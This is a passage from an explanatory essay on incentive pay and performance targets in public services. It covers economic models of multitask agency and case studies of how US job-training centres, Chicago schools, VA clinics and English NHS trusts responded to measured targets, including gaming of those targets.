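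The teacher chooses how much effort to put into teaching basic skills (t₁) and thinking (t₂). Together these produce a benefit B(t₁, t₂) for the authority, which may not be able to observe it.

The teacher's effort has a cost, C(t₁, t₂), measured in money. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that some work is pleasant, so the teacher willingly puts some effort into both tasks without a bonus and needs an incentive only to do more.

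The authority sees a noisy signal, the test score x = t₁ + ε, where ε is random error with mean zero and variance s₁. A class might do badly because of a flu outbreak, or well because the teacher guessed the questions.

The teacher's pay is a linear function of the score x, w = αx + β, where β is a fixed salary and α is the amount paid for each point. The authority chooses the weight α.

The teacher is risk-averse and so dislikes uncertain pay. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumptions about the teacher's preferences and the noise, the cost of this uncertainty is ½rs₁α², where r measures how strongly the teacher dislikes risk. Doubling α, the weight on the score, therefore quadruples this cost.

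Given α, the teacher raises effort on basic skills until the extra pay for a little more effort would only just make up for the extra burden. Effort on thinking earns no extra pay, so the teacher supplies it only up to the point where more would become a burden. The authority knows this and chooses α to maximize B − C − ½rs₁α². The fixed salary doesn't affect this choice, because it only determines how the two sides share the total.

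### The best weight on the test score

If the authority wants some effort on both tasks, the best weight is

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rs₁(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ is the value to the authority of a little more effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the same for thinking. C₁₁ is how fast the cost of an extra unit of effort on basic skills rises as the teacher puts more effort into them, and C₂₂ is the same for thinking. C₁₂ is how much the cost of an extra unit of effort on one task rises as the teacher does more of the other. It is positive when the tasks compete, perhaps for hours in the day, and negative when doing one makes the other easier.

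The numerator is the net value of one more unit of effort on basic skills. That unit is worth B₁, but the teacher then puts C₁₂/C₂₂ fewer units of effort into thinking, each worth B₂. The denominator makes the weight smaller when the test is noisy, when the teacher dislikes risk, or when it takes a large bonus to get much more effort.

The table gives the best weight for several values of C₁₂ and B₂ when C₁₁ = C₂₂ = 1, rs₁ = 1 and B₁ = 1. It also gives the resulting change in effort from the level the teacher would supply on a fixed salary.

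| C₁₂ | B₂ | Best weight on the score | Change in effort on basic skills | Change in effort on thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the tasks do not compete) | 1 | 0.50 | +0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 (the tasks compete) | 1 | 0.29 | +0.38 | −0.19 |
| 0.5 (the tasks compete) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 (each task helps the other) | 1 | 0.86 | +1.14 | +0.57 |

When the tasks compete, the bonus reduces effort on thinking below what the teacher would have supplied without it. The authority accepts this loss in the second row because the gain in basic skills is worth more. In the third row, thinking is worth twice as much, at 2 per unit. Each unit gained on basic skills means half a unit lost on thinking, so the gain and loss cancel out and the authority does best to pay a fixed salary. The last row supports paying teachers by results, if its advocates are right that drilling the basics makes the rest easier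 to teach.

An authority that overlooked the competition between tasks would set the weight at 0.5 in every case. Where thinking is worth 2, effort on basic skills would rise by 0.67 and effort on thinking would fall by 0.33, so the effects would cancel and pupils would benefit no more than before. But the teacher would work harder and bear more risk, leaving the authority and the teacher together 0.29 worse off than under a fixed salary. This loss would not be visible in the test scores, which would rise.

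If B₂ were higher still, the formula would give a negative weight, which means paying the teacher for low scores. Teachers could earn that money by telling pupils to answer badly, so the lowest practical weight is zero.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also considered work in which the agent cares only about total effort, not how it is divided among tasks. Any reward for the measured task then draws all the effort to it. Their example is a builder renovating a house, whose employer can check whether the job finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured qualities, the best contract has no bonus for finishing on time, even if the builder does not mind risk. They suggest this is why such bonuses are rare in home renovation and common in commercial building, where buyers can specify quality more exactly. They also mention a simpler explanation,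 that homeowners keep changing their minds about the design, which makes the deadline meaningless.

### Other ways to protect unmeasured work

An authority can also protect unmeasured work by dividing tasks differently among its workers. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that, in their model, a principal with two similar workers should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the rest. A school could have one teacher for basic skills, with a bonus for results, and another for essays and discussion, on a fixed salary. This works only if the tasks can be separated, and a patrol officer, for example, cannot easily leave courtesy to a colleague.

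An employer can encourage a task by paying for it or by forbidding whatever competes with it. A salesperson on commission loses money by running personal errands in working hours, so the employer has little need to forbid them. An official on a fixed salary loses no pay by doing the same and may need a rule. This gives a reason for some of the restrictions Wilson described in public agencies, which may be a reasonable substitute for rewards that would do harm, though the argument does not justify any particular rule.

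Holmstrom and Milgrom's evidence came from private firms. Studies of the electronics industry had found that the best predictor of whether a firm used its own sales staff or independent agents was how hard it was to measure an individual's sales. Fast-food chains usually paid the managers of company-owned restaurants no explicit bonus, while franchisees running almost identical restaurants kept at least 90 per cent of their sales revenue before costs. Franchisees own much of the restaurant's future value, so they have a reason to look after it, but a salaried manager with a large bonus for this month's sales might let the kitchen deteriorate. These patterns fit the model, but they were known before Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote and may have other explanations.

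### Baker on distorted measures

George Baker, an economist at Harvard Business School, showed in articles published in 1992 and 2002 that a measure can move closely with the goal and still be a bad basis for pay. Its suitability depends on whether the actions that raise the measure also raise the goal, and by similar amounts.

An employment office might aim to raise clients' earnings above what they would have been anyway. Placements and earnings may rise and fall together from year to year because both depend on the local economy. This correlation would exist even if the staff did nothing, so it cannot show what will happen when they start trying to increase placements.

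Suppose staff can put extra effort into coaching clients or into selecting people who would get a job without help. Each unit of coaching adds 1 to both the goal and the placement score. Each unit of selection adds 2 to the placement score but nothing to the goal. The cost of each kind of effort is half its square. If the ministry could pay for the goal, staff would supply one unit of coaching, worth 1 at a cost of 0.5, for a net gain of 0.5. If it can pay only for the placement score, the best rate is 0.2 per point. Staff then put 0.2 units of effort into coaching and 0.4 into selection, and the net gain is only 0.1.

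Baker expressed this distortion as an angle. The two actions' effects on the goal are (1, 0) and their effects on the placement score are (1, 2), which, drawn as arrows, point about 63 degrees apart. If noise does not matter, the ministry can get a share of the possible gain equal to the square of the cosine of the angle, which here is a fifth. It could get the whole gain at 0 degrees and none of it at 90 degrees, however accurately it counted placements.

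Instead of counting placements, the ministry could estimate the goal itself a year later from a small sample of clients. The estimate would be noisy, but selecting easy clients would not improve it. In this example, even if the placement count had no noise, it would be better to reward the estimate as long as r times the estimate's variance was below 4. Above that, staff would need so much compensation for the uncertainty that the distorted count would be the better choice. The calculation ignores the cost of tracing clients and the year's wait, which might well determine the better choice in practice.

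### Dixit on several principals

The authority in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model knows what it wants, but public bodies usually have several principals who want different things. In a 2002 review of public-sector incentives, the Princeton economist Avinash Dixit explained that when principals act separately, the official's overall incentives weaken, because each principal has a reason to undo part of what the others reward.

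Suppose a labour ministry cares only about lasting jobs and a finance ministry only about savings on benefits. The two results are equally valuable and equally noisy, rs is 1 for each, and work on one does not make work on the other easier or harder. Acting together, the ministries would put a weight of one-half on each result. Acting alone, the labour ministry does best to put a weight of two-thirds on lasting jobs and minus one-third on benefit savings, and the finance ministry does the reverse. Officials face the sum of the two schemes, which puts a weight of only one-third on each result.

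The penalties benefit both the officials and the ministry that imposes them. When the finance ministry rewards savings, officials' pay depends partly on luck. The labour ministry can offer them a steadier salary in return for some of the money they earn when savings are high. The officials then bear less risk, and the labour ministry does not care that they will work less hard on savings. With n principals in this example, the total weight falls to 1/(1 + n), or one sixth with five principals.

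Ministries rarely write separate pay schemes for the same official, so the negative weights are best understood as hostile hearings, delayed approvals or budget cuts for a body that does too much of what another principal wants. A public body's incentives may therefore be weak because it answers to more than one principal, in which case a new manager could not strengthen them by setting bolder targets. One remedy is to let each principal reward or punish only results in its own field, which in this example would bring both weights back to 0.5. This would be hard to apply where the fields overlap, as when the finance ministry objects to the cost of helping people into lasting jobs.

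### How far the assumptions hold

The model uses linear pay, in which every extra point earns the same amount. Holmstrom and Milgrom justified this with a result from their 1987 work. Under their assumptions about noise and risk, if the agent can watch results build up and adjust effort, the best contract is linear and depends only on the final total. A fixed rate for each placement, for example, gives an employee the same reason to work every day.

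Holmstrom and Milgrom thought their model best suited to pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year. Official targets often work more like the Soviet bonus, and the model does not cover that bonus's threshold and ratchet effects. A public body with such targets may face these effects as well as the neglect of unmeasured tasks.

It also treats the reward as money. Officials often care more about promotion, their organisation's reputation or keeping an inspector away. The same reasoning applies to these, since α can stand for anything that makes a higher score more attractive, but a ministry cannot set them as precisely as a rate of pay. *On the folly of hoping for A*, a chapter in the accounting and control collection *Performance Measurement and Management Control* (2008), argues that writers influenced by Kerr increasingly reduced reward systems to incentive pay and stopped looking at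 the other ways firms influence staff.

A more serious problem is that the model treats the effort people supply willingly as fixed. Many teachers and nurses do unmeasured work because they think it is right, and some may do less of it if a bonus makes the job feel like a series of transactions. In the table's first row, where the tasks don't compete, the bonus is worth 0.25 to the authority and the teacher together. It would do more harm than good if it lowered the teacher's willing effort by more than 0.125 on each task. A bonus could also increase willing effort if it made staff feel that somebody had noticed their work. The theory cannot show which effect is larger, and researchers later ran field trials of incentive pay to find out.

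## Results-based management in the United States, 1982 to 2026

After programme budgeting ended in the civilian departments, American reformers still wanted to judge agencies by what they achieved. In 1982 Congress tried this on a single programme, offering job-training centres extra money if enough of their trainees found work. In the 1990s President Clinton's "Reinventing Government" campaign promised managers more freedom over their methods if they answered for their results. Congress applied a mild version of this approach to most federal agencies in 1993 and a much stricter one to schools in 2002. The best evidence on how the approach worked comes from job training and schools, where the measures had consequences and researchers could check them against other evidence.

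### Plans, ratings and budgets

The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 was the first statute to make most agencies set goals, measure their performance and report it to Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to the Government Performance and Results Act (GPRA)* (2012). Each agency had to write a multiyear strategic plan, an annual plan and an annual report. By 2003 the annual plans ran to more than 13,000 pages, and the White House complained that they had little effect on budgets.

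President George W. Bush's budget office had introduced the Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART) the year before to change this. Officials answered about 25 questions on each programme, which produced a score out of 100. Half the score depended on results, and the rest on the programme's purpose, planning and management. A score of 85 or more made a programme "effective" and one below 50 made it "ineffective", but a programme without acceptable measures was labelled "results not demonstrated" whatever its score. By the 2008 budget the office had assessed 973 programmes, which Norcross and Adamson put at 96 per cent of the federal budget.

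The scores had some influence on the president's budget requests to Congress. Fraser and Miller (2004), in *"PART" of the Solution*, counted twenty programmes that he proposed to close or cut sharply because of low scores. John Gilmour and David Lewis (2006) compared scores with proposed funding for 234 programmes in the 2004 budget. Programmes with higher scores tended to receive more favourable funding proposals, but the link weakened once they allowed for political support. In a second paper, *Assessing Performance Budgeting at OMB*, they found that scores mattered more for small and medium programmes than for large ones in the 2005 budget, and that scores for results mattered less than scores for purpose. A White House that disliked a programme could have given it a low score and also proposed a small budget for it, so these correlations may overstate the effect of the ratings.

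The ratings seem to have had very little influence on Congress's final funding decisions. Carolyn Heinrich (2012), in *How Credible Is the Evidence, and Does It Matter?*, examined 95 health and social programmes. Programmes without numerical evidence scored lower, so the raters apparently took evidence seriously, but she found no discernible effect of the scores on funding over time.

The effect on management is harder to judge. The IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Managing Performance* credits two decades of reform with moving officials' attention from activities to outcomes. But Donald Moynihan and Stéphane Lavertu (2012), using surveys of federal managers, found that those who took part in the routines of the act and the rating tool used performance figures more to refine their goals and measures, but not more to make other decisions.

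The Obama administration dropped the rating tool, and Congress amended the 1993 act with the *GPRA Modernization Act of 2010*, which made the larger agencies choose a few priority goals, review progress every quarter and appoint a chief operating officer to oversee the work. PolicyRisk's *Government Performance & Results Act (GPRA)* (2026) describes the amended law as still in force in May 2026. Agencies must publish new strategic plans early in each president's second year, so the latest were due in February 2026, and they set new priority goals every two years. An agency that misses a goal does not automatically lose money, but if it misses the goal three years in a row, the budget office must recommend a remedy to Congress.

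### How job-training centres earned their awards

The Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 paid for training and job-search help for poor people through more than 600 local centres. The Act was meant to raise their earnings and employment, but the Labor Department needed figures sooner, so it judged centres by how trainees were doing when they left. The most important measure was the share who had a job on their official exit date. Other measures covered trainees' wages and the centre's cost for each person placed in a job.

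Courty and Marschke (2011), in *The JTPA Incentive System*, described how 16 states applied the scheme between 1987 and 1989. The standard for the employment rate started from a national figure, 62.4 per cent in 1987, chosen so that about three-quarters of centres would beat it. The department adjusted this figure for local conditions. Each extra percentage point of local unemployment lowered the standard by about 0.6 points, and a larger share of welfare recipients among the trainees also lowered it. In the department's worked example, a centre with above-average unemployment and many disadvantaged trainees had to reach only 56.6 per cent. These adjustments partly met Ridley and Simon's objection to comparing cities with different conditions. But centres chose many of their trainees, so they could influence their own standards.

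A successful centre received an award that increased its training budget. In 1987 the average award was worth 7 per cent of the centre's budget, and the largest was worth 57 per cent. Centres could spend up to 30 per cent of an award on staff pay, though Courty and Marschke found little evidence that centres paid that much in bonuses. Managers had other reasons to want the money, including professional standing and more help for their clients, and mayors liked to boast of the awards.

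The scores were averages, so a centre gained nothing by training more people, and it could lose an award by admitting an applicant who was unlikely to find work. A centre might therefore do better to leave money unspent. Mississippi responded by reserving part of its award money for centres that spent at least 85 per cent of their budgets.

### Timing the exits

Centres also had some control over the exit date, because they could wait up to 90 days after training ended before recording a trainee's result. The best strategy was to record trainees with jobs at once and delay recording the others until they found work or the 90 days ran out. Using data from the national experiment described below, Courty and Marschke estimated that this timing raised the recorded employment rate from 47.0 to 58.3 per cent, with no change in trainees' actual employment.

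At the end of the year, a centre had to decide what to do with trainees who had finished training but were still out of work. Suppose the standard is 60 per cent, the centre has already recorded 100 exits, and 20 of these trainees remain.

| Employed among the first 100 | Best choice on the last day | Final employment rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | Record all 20 now | 67% |
| 66 | Record 10 now and hold 10 for next year | 60% |
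| 55 | Record all 20 now | 46% |

In the last row the centre has missed its award anyway, so it releases its jobless trainees now to keep them out of next year's results. Courty and Marschke found this pattern in the records, where centres far above or far below the standard released their jobless trainees sooner than those close to it.

This timing affected training as well as paperwork. Centres were more likely to cut training short in June, the last month of their year, and people in training that month gained less in earnings. Gains were also smaller at the centres that timed exits most. Courty and Marschke concluded that staff were diverting effort from training to the figures. The comparison between centres is weaker evidence than the pattern of exits, since a badly run centre might both train people poorly and spend more time on its score.

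Between 1988 and 1992 the department moved to measuring employment and earnings three months after trainees left. It also dropped the cost measure, which officials had blamed for short, cheap courses. Gerald Marschke's 2002 study, which Courty and Marschke summarise, found that the later measurement date encouraged training that raised long-term earnings. Dropping the cost measure had the opposite effect, because centres then offered more classroom vocational training, which was the most expensive kind and had the smallest gains. Staff also found ways to raise the new scores, such as giving former trainees transport money to keep them in work until the follow-up date.

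This change allowed a fairly direct test of Goodhart's law. In *A General Test of Gaming*, Courty and Marschke compared how closely a measure tracked the programme's true goal before and after the measure began to count towards awards. They found some evidence that the link weakened.

### Whether the scores predicted lasting gains

A score can favour the wrong trainees even if nobody manipulates it. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011), in *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, tested this with a national experiment of about 20,000 people at 16 centres. A lottery gave some accepted applicants access to the programme and kept the others out for 18 months.

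An experiment can estimate the average gain for a group but not the gain for each person. The researchers therefore sorted the adults into 43 overlapping groups by characteristics such as age, schooling and how recently they had worked. For each group they estimated the programme's effect on earnings and employment over 18 and 30 months, and checked whether groups with better short-term scores had gained more. The table shows the percentage of the variation between groups in 30-month earnings gains that each score accounts for.

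| Short-term score | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage at exit | Higher score, smaller gain (4.3%) | Higher score, smaller gain (1.7%) |
| Weekly earnings 13 weeks later | Higher score, smaller gain (0.3%) | Higher score, smaller gain (1.0%) |
| Employed at exit | Higher score, smaller gain (0.7%) | Higher score, larger gain (1.0%) |
| Employed 13 weeks later | Higher score, smaller gain (0.2%) | Higher score, larger gain (8.1%) |

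Most of these relationships are too weak to distinguish from zero. The strongest in the analysis accounted for only about 12 per cent of the variation and was negative, with groups of women who had higher wages at exit showing smaller gains in employment over 18 months. Measuring 13 weeks after exit usually made the prediction worse, so the department's reform made exits harder to exploit without making the scores a better guide to who benefited. *The Performance of Performance Standards* (2002), an earlier paper by the same researchers, suggests one reason is that successful training can lead people to study further, which lowers their earnings at first.

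Critics of the scheme worried most about cream skimming, in which centres pick applicants who will find work easily. Heckman and colleagues found little sign that it reduced the programme's total benefit. Among women, the estimated gain was about $800 over 18 months across most of the range of earnings, but zero for the bottom fifth. This estimate assumes that training does not change how people rank by earnings. If the estimate is right, favouring the most employable applicants may have been unfair to those in greatest need, but it did not waste much money.

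The centres in the experiment were volunteers, and the estimates for individual groups are imprecise. The analysis tests whether the scores pointed centres towards the people who would benefit most, not whether the whole scheme did more good than harm. If the awards raised every group's gains by making all staff work harder, the analysis would not have detected the improvement.

Heckman and colleagues found six other studies of the same question, four of which reached similar conclusions. The most favourable concerned a programme that trained welfare recipients as home health aides. Everyone received similar training for the same kind of job, so differences in scores were less likely to come from differences in clients or courses. The programme that replaced job training under the 1982 act measured results six months after placement. *Performance Standards and Improving Government Performance*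 notes that GAO reported in 2002 that centres were still choosing clients with their own scores in mind.

### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

Under school accountability, teachers could raise test scores by teaching better, by teaching only what the test covered, or by changing pupils' answers. Chicago introduced a strict version in 1996, putting schools with low reading scores on probation and requiring pupils in some grades to reach a minimum score to move up. A study by Brian Jacob, which Courty and Marschke cite, found that reading and maths scores rose sharply, but teachers put less effort into science and social studies, as the multitask model would predict. Teachers also placed more pupils in special education.

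Jacob and Levitt (2002), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for cheating in the test answers of Chicago pupils in grades three to seven from 1993 to 2000. Their data covered more than 40,000 classroom-years (a classroom-year is one class in one year). They relied on two signs. The first was a large jump in a class's scores followed by a poor result the next year, since gains from cheating don't carry over to later tests. The second was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as a block of identical answers across many pupils, or a class that got hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

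Either sign can appear by chance, so Jacob and Levitt estimated how often both would appear together if nobody cheated. For example, if 5 per cent of 1,000 honest classrooms had an unusual jump, 5 per cent had suspicious answers, and the two were unrelated, only two or three classrooms should have both (1,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 2.5). If 30 out of 1,000 actual classrooms had both, chance would not explain about 27 of them. Their actual calculation also allowed for the two signs being linked even without cheating.

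In one suspect classroom, more than half the pupils gave the same answers to nine consecutive questions near the end of the test. Their average score rose by the equivalent of 1.7 school years, compared with 0.9 in a typical class, and fell the following year.

Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating took place in at least 4 to 5 per cent of classrooms each year. The true figure is probably higher, because their method misses teachers who gave pupils extra time or changed only a few answers. The method also failed to catch many moderate cases when the researchers altered answer sheets themselves to test it, and it cannot prove that a particular teacher cheated. After the 1996 reforms, cheating rose sharply in classrooms with many low-achieving pupils but not in the others, which fits Campbell's prediction that corruption grows with the pressure on an indicator.

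Chicago then let the researchers test their method. *Catching Cheating Teachers* reports that the school system retested more than 100 classrooms in spring 2002. Classes the researchers had identified beforehand as likely cheaters lost much of their gains. Classes with large gains but no suspicious answers kept theirs, as did classes chosen at random. Anyone who used the size of the gain alone as a sign of cheating would have accused some of the best teachers in the city.

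### Pupils near the pass mark, and what others learned

The No Child Left Behind Act, which President Bush signed in January 2002, applied test-based accountability nationwide. States had to test reading and maths every year from third to eighth grade, and schools that repeatedly missed their targets faced increasingly severe penalties. Every child was supposed to be "proficient" by 2014 (Regenstein, Boer and Zavitkovsky, 2018, *Establishing Achievable Goals*). Each state chose its own tests and pass marks.

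A school's result depended on how many pupils passed, so moving a pupil from just below the pass mark to just above it counted for more than a much larger improvement by a pupil far below it. In *Left Behind by Design* (2010), Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach looked for this effect in Chicago by comparing fifth-graders who took the state test in 2002, when it first counted under the new law, with fifth-graders from 2001 with similar third-grade scores. Pupils in the middle of the range did noticeably better in reading and maths. Those in roughly the bottom fifth did not, and the results for the strongest pupils were mixed.

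The 1996 reforms had produced a similar pattern, and the gains shifted with the height of the pass mark. Both findings make it more likely that teachers were concentrating on pupils within reach of the pass mark. But Neal and Schanzenbach did not observe lessons. They also compared one year's pupils with another's, so other changes in the schools could have affected the results.

Pupils across the country did learn more maths under No Child Left Behind. Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob (2011), in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement*, used the National Assessment of Educational Progress. This test is given to samples of pupils and has no consequences for their teachers, so schools had little reason to coach for it or cheat on it. Dee and Jacob compared states that had already attached consequences to school results before 2002, where the law changed less, with the other states,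 before and after the law.

By 2007 the law had raised fourth-grade maths scores by about 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 59th percentile. Eighth-grade maths also improved, especially among low achievers, but reading did not improve in either grade. The estimate assumes that the two sets of states would otherwise have continued on their earlier trends. It also does not isolate the effect of the targets, because the law led districts to spend nearly $600 more per pupil, as Dee and Jacob found in a companion paper.

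The gains among weak pupils may be consistent with the findings from Chicago, because weaker pupils are more likely to be within reach of a low pass mark, and many states set theirs low. No state reached universal proficiency by 2014, and in 2015 Congress replaced the law with one that let states set their own long-term goals.

### The veterans' waiting lists

From 2011 the Department of Veterans Affairs expected its clinics to see patients within 14 days of the date the patient wanted, and waiting times counted towards managers' pay awards. In 2014 a doctor who had worked at its hospital in Phoenix, Arizona, alleged that staff were hiding long waits and that patients had died.

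In a review published that May, the department's inspector general checked the records of 226 Phoenix patients who had waited for a first primary care appointment. Official data showed an average wait of 24 days for these patients, with 43 per cent waiting more than 14. The inspector general found an average of 115 days, with about 84 per cent waiting more than 14.

Clerks could shorten a recorded wait by finding the first free appointment, perhaps three months away, and entering that day as the one the patient wanted, so the computer showed no wait. Other patients never appeared on the official electronic list, so they did not count towards the waiting figures and staff could easily forget them. The May report identified 1,700 of these patients, and by August investigators had found more than 3,500 veterans on unofficial lists, some of which were paper printouts.

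In the final report, the inspector general was more cautious about the deaths. Investigators reviewed the records of 3,409 patients and found 28 with clinically significant delays in care, six of whom had died, but they could not conclude that the delays had caused the deaths. The department's own audit of its clinics, published in June 2014, gave some indication of how common the practice was beyond Phoenix: 13 per cent of the scheduling staff interviewed said somebody had told them to enter a date other than the one the patient had asked for.

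Senior officials had known about the problem for years. A 2010 internal memorandum listed the tricks clinics were using, and GAO reported in 2012 that the waiting-time data were unreliable. The June audit concluded that clinics could not meet the 14-day target with the available staff and growing demand for appointments. Managers who recorded waits honestly would therefore have looked worse than those who did not.

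Eric Shinseki, the secretary of veterans affairs, resigned two days after the May report. The department removed the 14-day target from managers' performance plans, and in August Congress barred it from using waiting times to decide their bonuses. The same law provided $10 billion to let veterans see private doctors if they faced a wait of more than 30 days or lived more than 40 miles from a clinic. Accurate records alone would not have shortened the queue, so the law provided a further $5 billion, mainly to hire medical staff and improve buildings.

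## Waiting-time targets in England, 1998 to 2010

More than a decade before the scandal in Phoenix, ministers in London set waiting-time targets for English hospitals, with severe penalties for missing them and extra money to help meet them. The National Health Service (NHS) is funded by taxes and treats patients without charge, so it had long rationed care by making people wait. In the early 1990s some patients waited more than two years for an operation. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland took charge of their own health services from 1999 and did not copy the English penalties, so researchers could compare English hospitals with similar ones there.

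### Public Service Agreements and star ratings

From 1998 Tony Blair's government attached performance targets, set out in Public Service Agreements, to each department's budget. About ten of the targets covered health care. In 2001 Blair added a Delivery Unit, which worked directly for him and tracked a short list of priorities, including two or three health targets.

Before the system was fully in place, the economists Goddard, Mannion and Smith (1998) warned of its risks in *The NHS Performance Framework*. They welcomed more measurement but expected the familiar side effects, including neglect of unmeasured work and misreporting. They also criticised the previous government for citing shorter waits as proof that its Patient's Charter had worked. Waiting times were the Charter's main measure, so a fair test also needed to look at other parts of care.

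The main source of pressure on hospitals was the star rating. From 2001 the Department of Health gave each NHS trust, an organisation that runs hospitals, ambulances or other services, an annual score from zero to three stars. The score drew on about 50 measures but emphasised a few key targets. Ministers published the ratings, and managers of trusts that scored badly risked losing their jobs. Trusts that scored well gained more freedom from central control and could keep some of their surpluses.

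In 2000 the government announced that by March 2001 nobody should wait more than 18 months for a planned admission, and that this limit would fall in steps to six months by the end of 2005. *You Don't Always Get What You Want*, from the health economics institute OHE, gives the next step as 18 weeks in 2008, a limit ministers used again for a target in 2026. The schedule avoided the ratchet effect because it did not depend on a hospital's own results.

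Other key targets limited patients' time in an accident and emergency (A&E) department to four hours and required ambulances to reach 75 per cent of immediately life-threatening calls within eight minutes.

### Improvement in the official figures

Bevan and Hood called the system "targets and terror" and compared it to Soviet planning, but acknowledged that the reported results were dramatic. The share of A&E patients who stayed more than four hours fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent between April and June 2004, although more people were using the departments.

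Ambulance services had had an eight-minute target for the most urgent calls since 1996, but in 1999–2000 some reached only 40 per cent of those calls in time. By the end of 2002–03, the first year in which the target was a key part of their star ratings, even the worst service reached close to 70 per cent. This timing suggests that the penalties tied to the ratings made the difference.

At the end of March 2003, almost nobody on an English waiting list had waited more than a year for admission, compared with 10 per cent of those on lists in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland.

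### Dials, tin openers and four kinds of provider

Bevan and Hood doubted that such figures could show how well the health service was doing. They argued that governing by targets relies on synecdoche, or taking a part for the whole. Ministers judge a hospital by the work they can measure and assume that the rest either does not matter or is going equally well.

Bevan and Hood borrowed a distinction between two kinds of indicator. A *dial* measures performance directly, while a *tin opener* only gives an overseer a reason to investigate. A hospital's raw death rate is a tin opener, because it may be high due to poor surgery or because the hospital accepts the sickest patients. Treating it as a dial gives surgeons a reason to turn away high-risk patients, and Bevan and Hood mention anecdotal evidence that some did.

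The star ratings contained few good measures of whether treatment worked, though waiting times appeared to measure performance directly. Rowan and colleagues, cited by Bevan and Hood, found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the quality of its adult critical care. A trust could therefore keep the top rating of three stars while running a dangerous service.

Whether targets lead to gaming also depends on the people who have to meet them. Bevan and Hood sorted providers into four types.

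| Type | Attitude to ministers' goals | Treatment of bad results | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saint | May not share them all, but has a strong sense of public service | Reports them voluntarily | St George's in London, which suspended its own heart and lung transplants in 2000 |
| Honest trier | Broadly shares them | Does not volunteer them, but does not hide them | Bristol Royal Infirmary, where many children died after heart surgery |
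| Reactive gamer | Broadly shares them | Games the figures when there is a reason and an opportunity | Local health bodies that met a 48-hour target for seeing a family doctor by refusing to book further ahead |
| Rational maniac | Does not share them | Manipulates data to conceal what is going on | Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients |

Targets work well if most providers are saints or honest triers and stay that way. But suppose two hospitals narrowly miss a target. One reports the miss and loses a star and perhaps its chief executive, while the other alters its records to show that it met the target and is praised. Honest managers elsewhere see the first hospital punished for its honesty, and some start gaming their own targets. Bevan and Hood compared this to Gresham's law, the principle that bad money drives out good.

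Ministers who know only that a hospital met its target cannot tell whether it improved, neglected other work, followed the target's wording but not its purpose, or falsified the figure.

### How trusts gamed the targets

The Commission for Health Improvement, an inspectorate, found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. In accurate records, the number of calls should fall gradually as response times get longer, but some trusts' records had a spike at eight minutes and very few calls just after it. Trusts also classified calls differently, putting anywhere from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent in the most urgent category, so the percentages of these calls they reached within eight minutes were hard to compare.

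Some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring A&E waits. Others kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which left fewer ambulances for new emergencies. A separate target required emergency patients to reach a bed within 12 hours. Some staff met it by moving trolleys into hallways and calling them beds.

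Patients also reported longer waits than hospitals did. According to official figures, 96 per cent of A&E patients left within four hours in 2004–05, but only 77 per cent of patients surveyed said they had. People may misjudge how long they waited, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference of 19 percentage points.

The clearest harm came from a waiting-time target for new patients at an eye clinic. One large hospital met the target by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. According to the hospital's incident reports, 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. A parliamentary committee thought the true number was probably higher.

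Bevan and Hood concluded that a significant minority of trusts were gaming their targets, from 7 to 33 per cent in the studies they cited. The lower figure comes from Audit Commission spot checks in 2002, which found deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three of 41 trusts. Nobody audited the figures systematically, so the true share is unknown.

Bevan and Hood also thought that the ratings had made gaming more common, but their evidence for this is weaker. In 2001 the National Audit Office reported that nine trusts had improperly changed their waiting lists, three of them for about three years or more, so some gaming began before the star ratings.

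They did not want to abolish targets. They recommended regular audits of the data, some unpredictability in what assessors would check, and more in-person visits, because staff often tip off inspectors about problems that do not appear in the figures.

### England compared with Scotland

Carol Propper, an economist then at the University of Bristol, led two studies of whether the targets had reduced English waits for planned treatment. Her team used a *difference-in-differences* method, similar to the one in Dee and Jacob's study of No Child Left Behind, and subtracted the change in Scottish waits from the change in English waits over the same years. Scotland also had waiting-time goals, but it did not publish hospitals' results or threaten managers' jobs over them, so the comparison tests the effect of England's publicity and job threats more than the effect of having targets.

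In *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2007), Propper, Sutton and colleagues found that the policy cut the share of people on the list who had waited over a year by close to 60 per cent, and the share who had waited over six months by about 20 per cent. The size of the effect depended on which of three data sources they used, but all three showed a reduction.

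The second, in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008), examined how long treated patients had waited. The estimates imply the following changes between 1997–99 and 2000–04, rounded to the nearest day.

| Wait | Change in Scotland | Change in England | Estimated effect of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | +3 | +4 | +1 |
| Longer than 75 per cent of waits | +15 | +3 | −11 |
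| Longer than 90 per cent of waits | +34 | −21 | −55 |
| Average | +8 | −4 | −13 |

The longest waits in England became much shorter, as ministers intended, while the typical wait hardly changed. But more than half of the 55-day estimate comes from waits growing in Scotland, so it is right only if English waits would have grown similarly without the policy. This is plausible, because trends in the two countries were alike before 1999 apart from a small earlier fall in the longest English waits, but it cannot be proved. *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) compared England with Wales and also found that the English system reduced waits.

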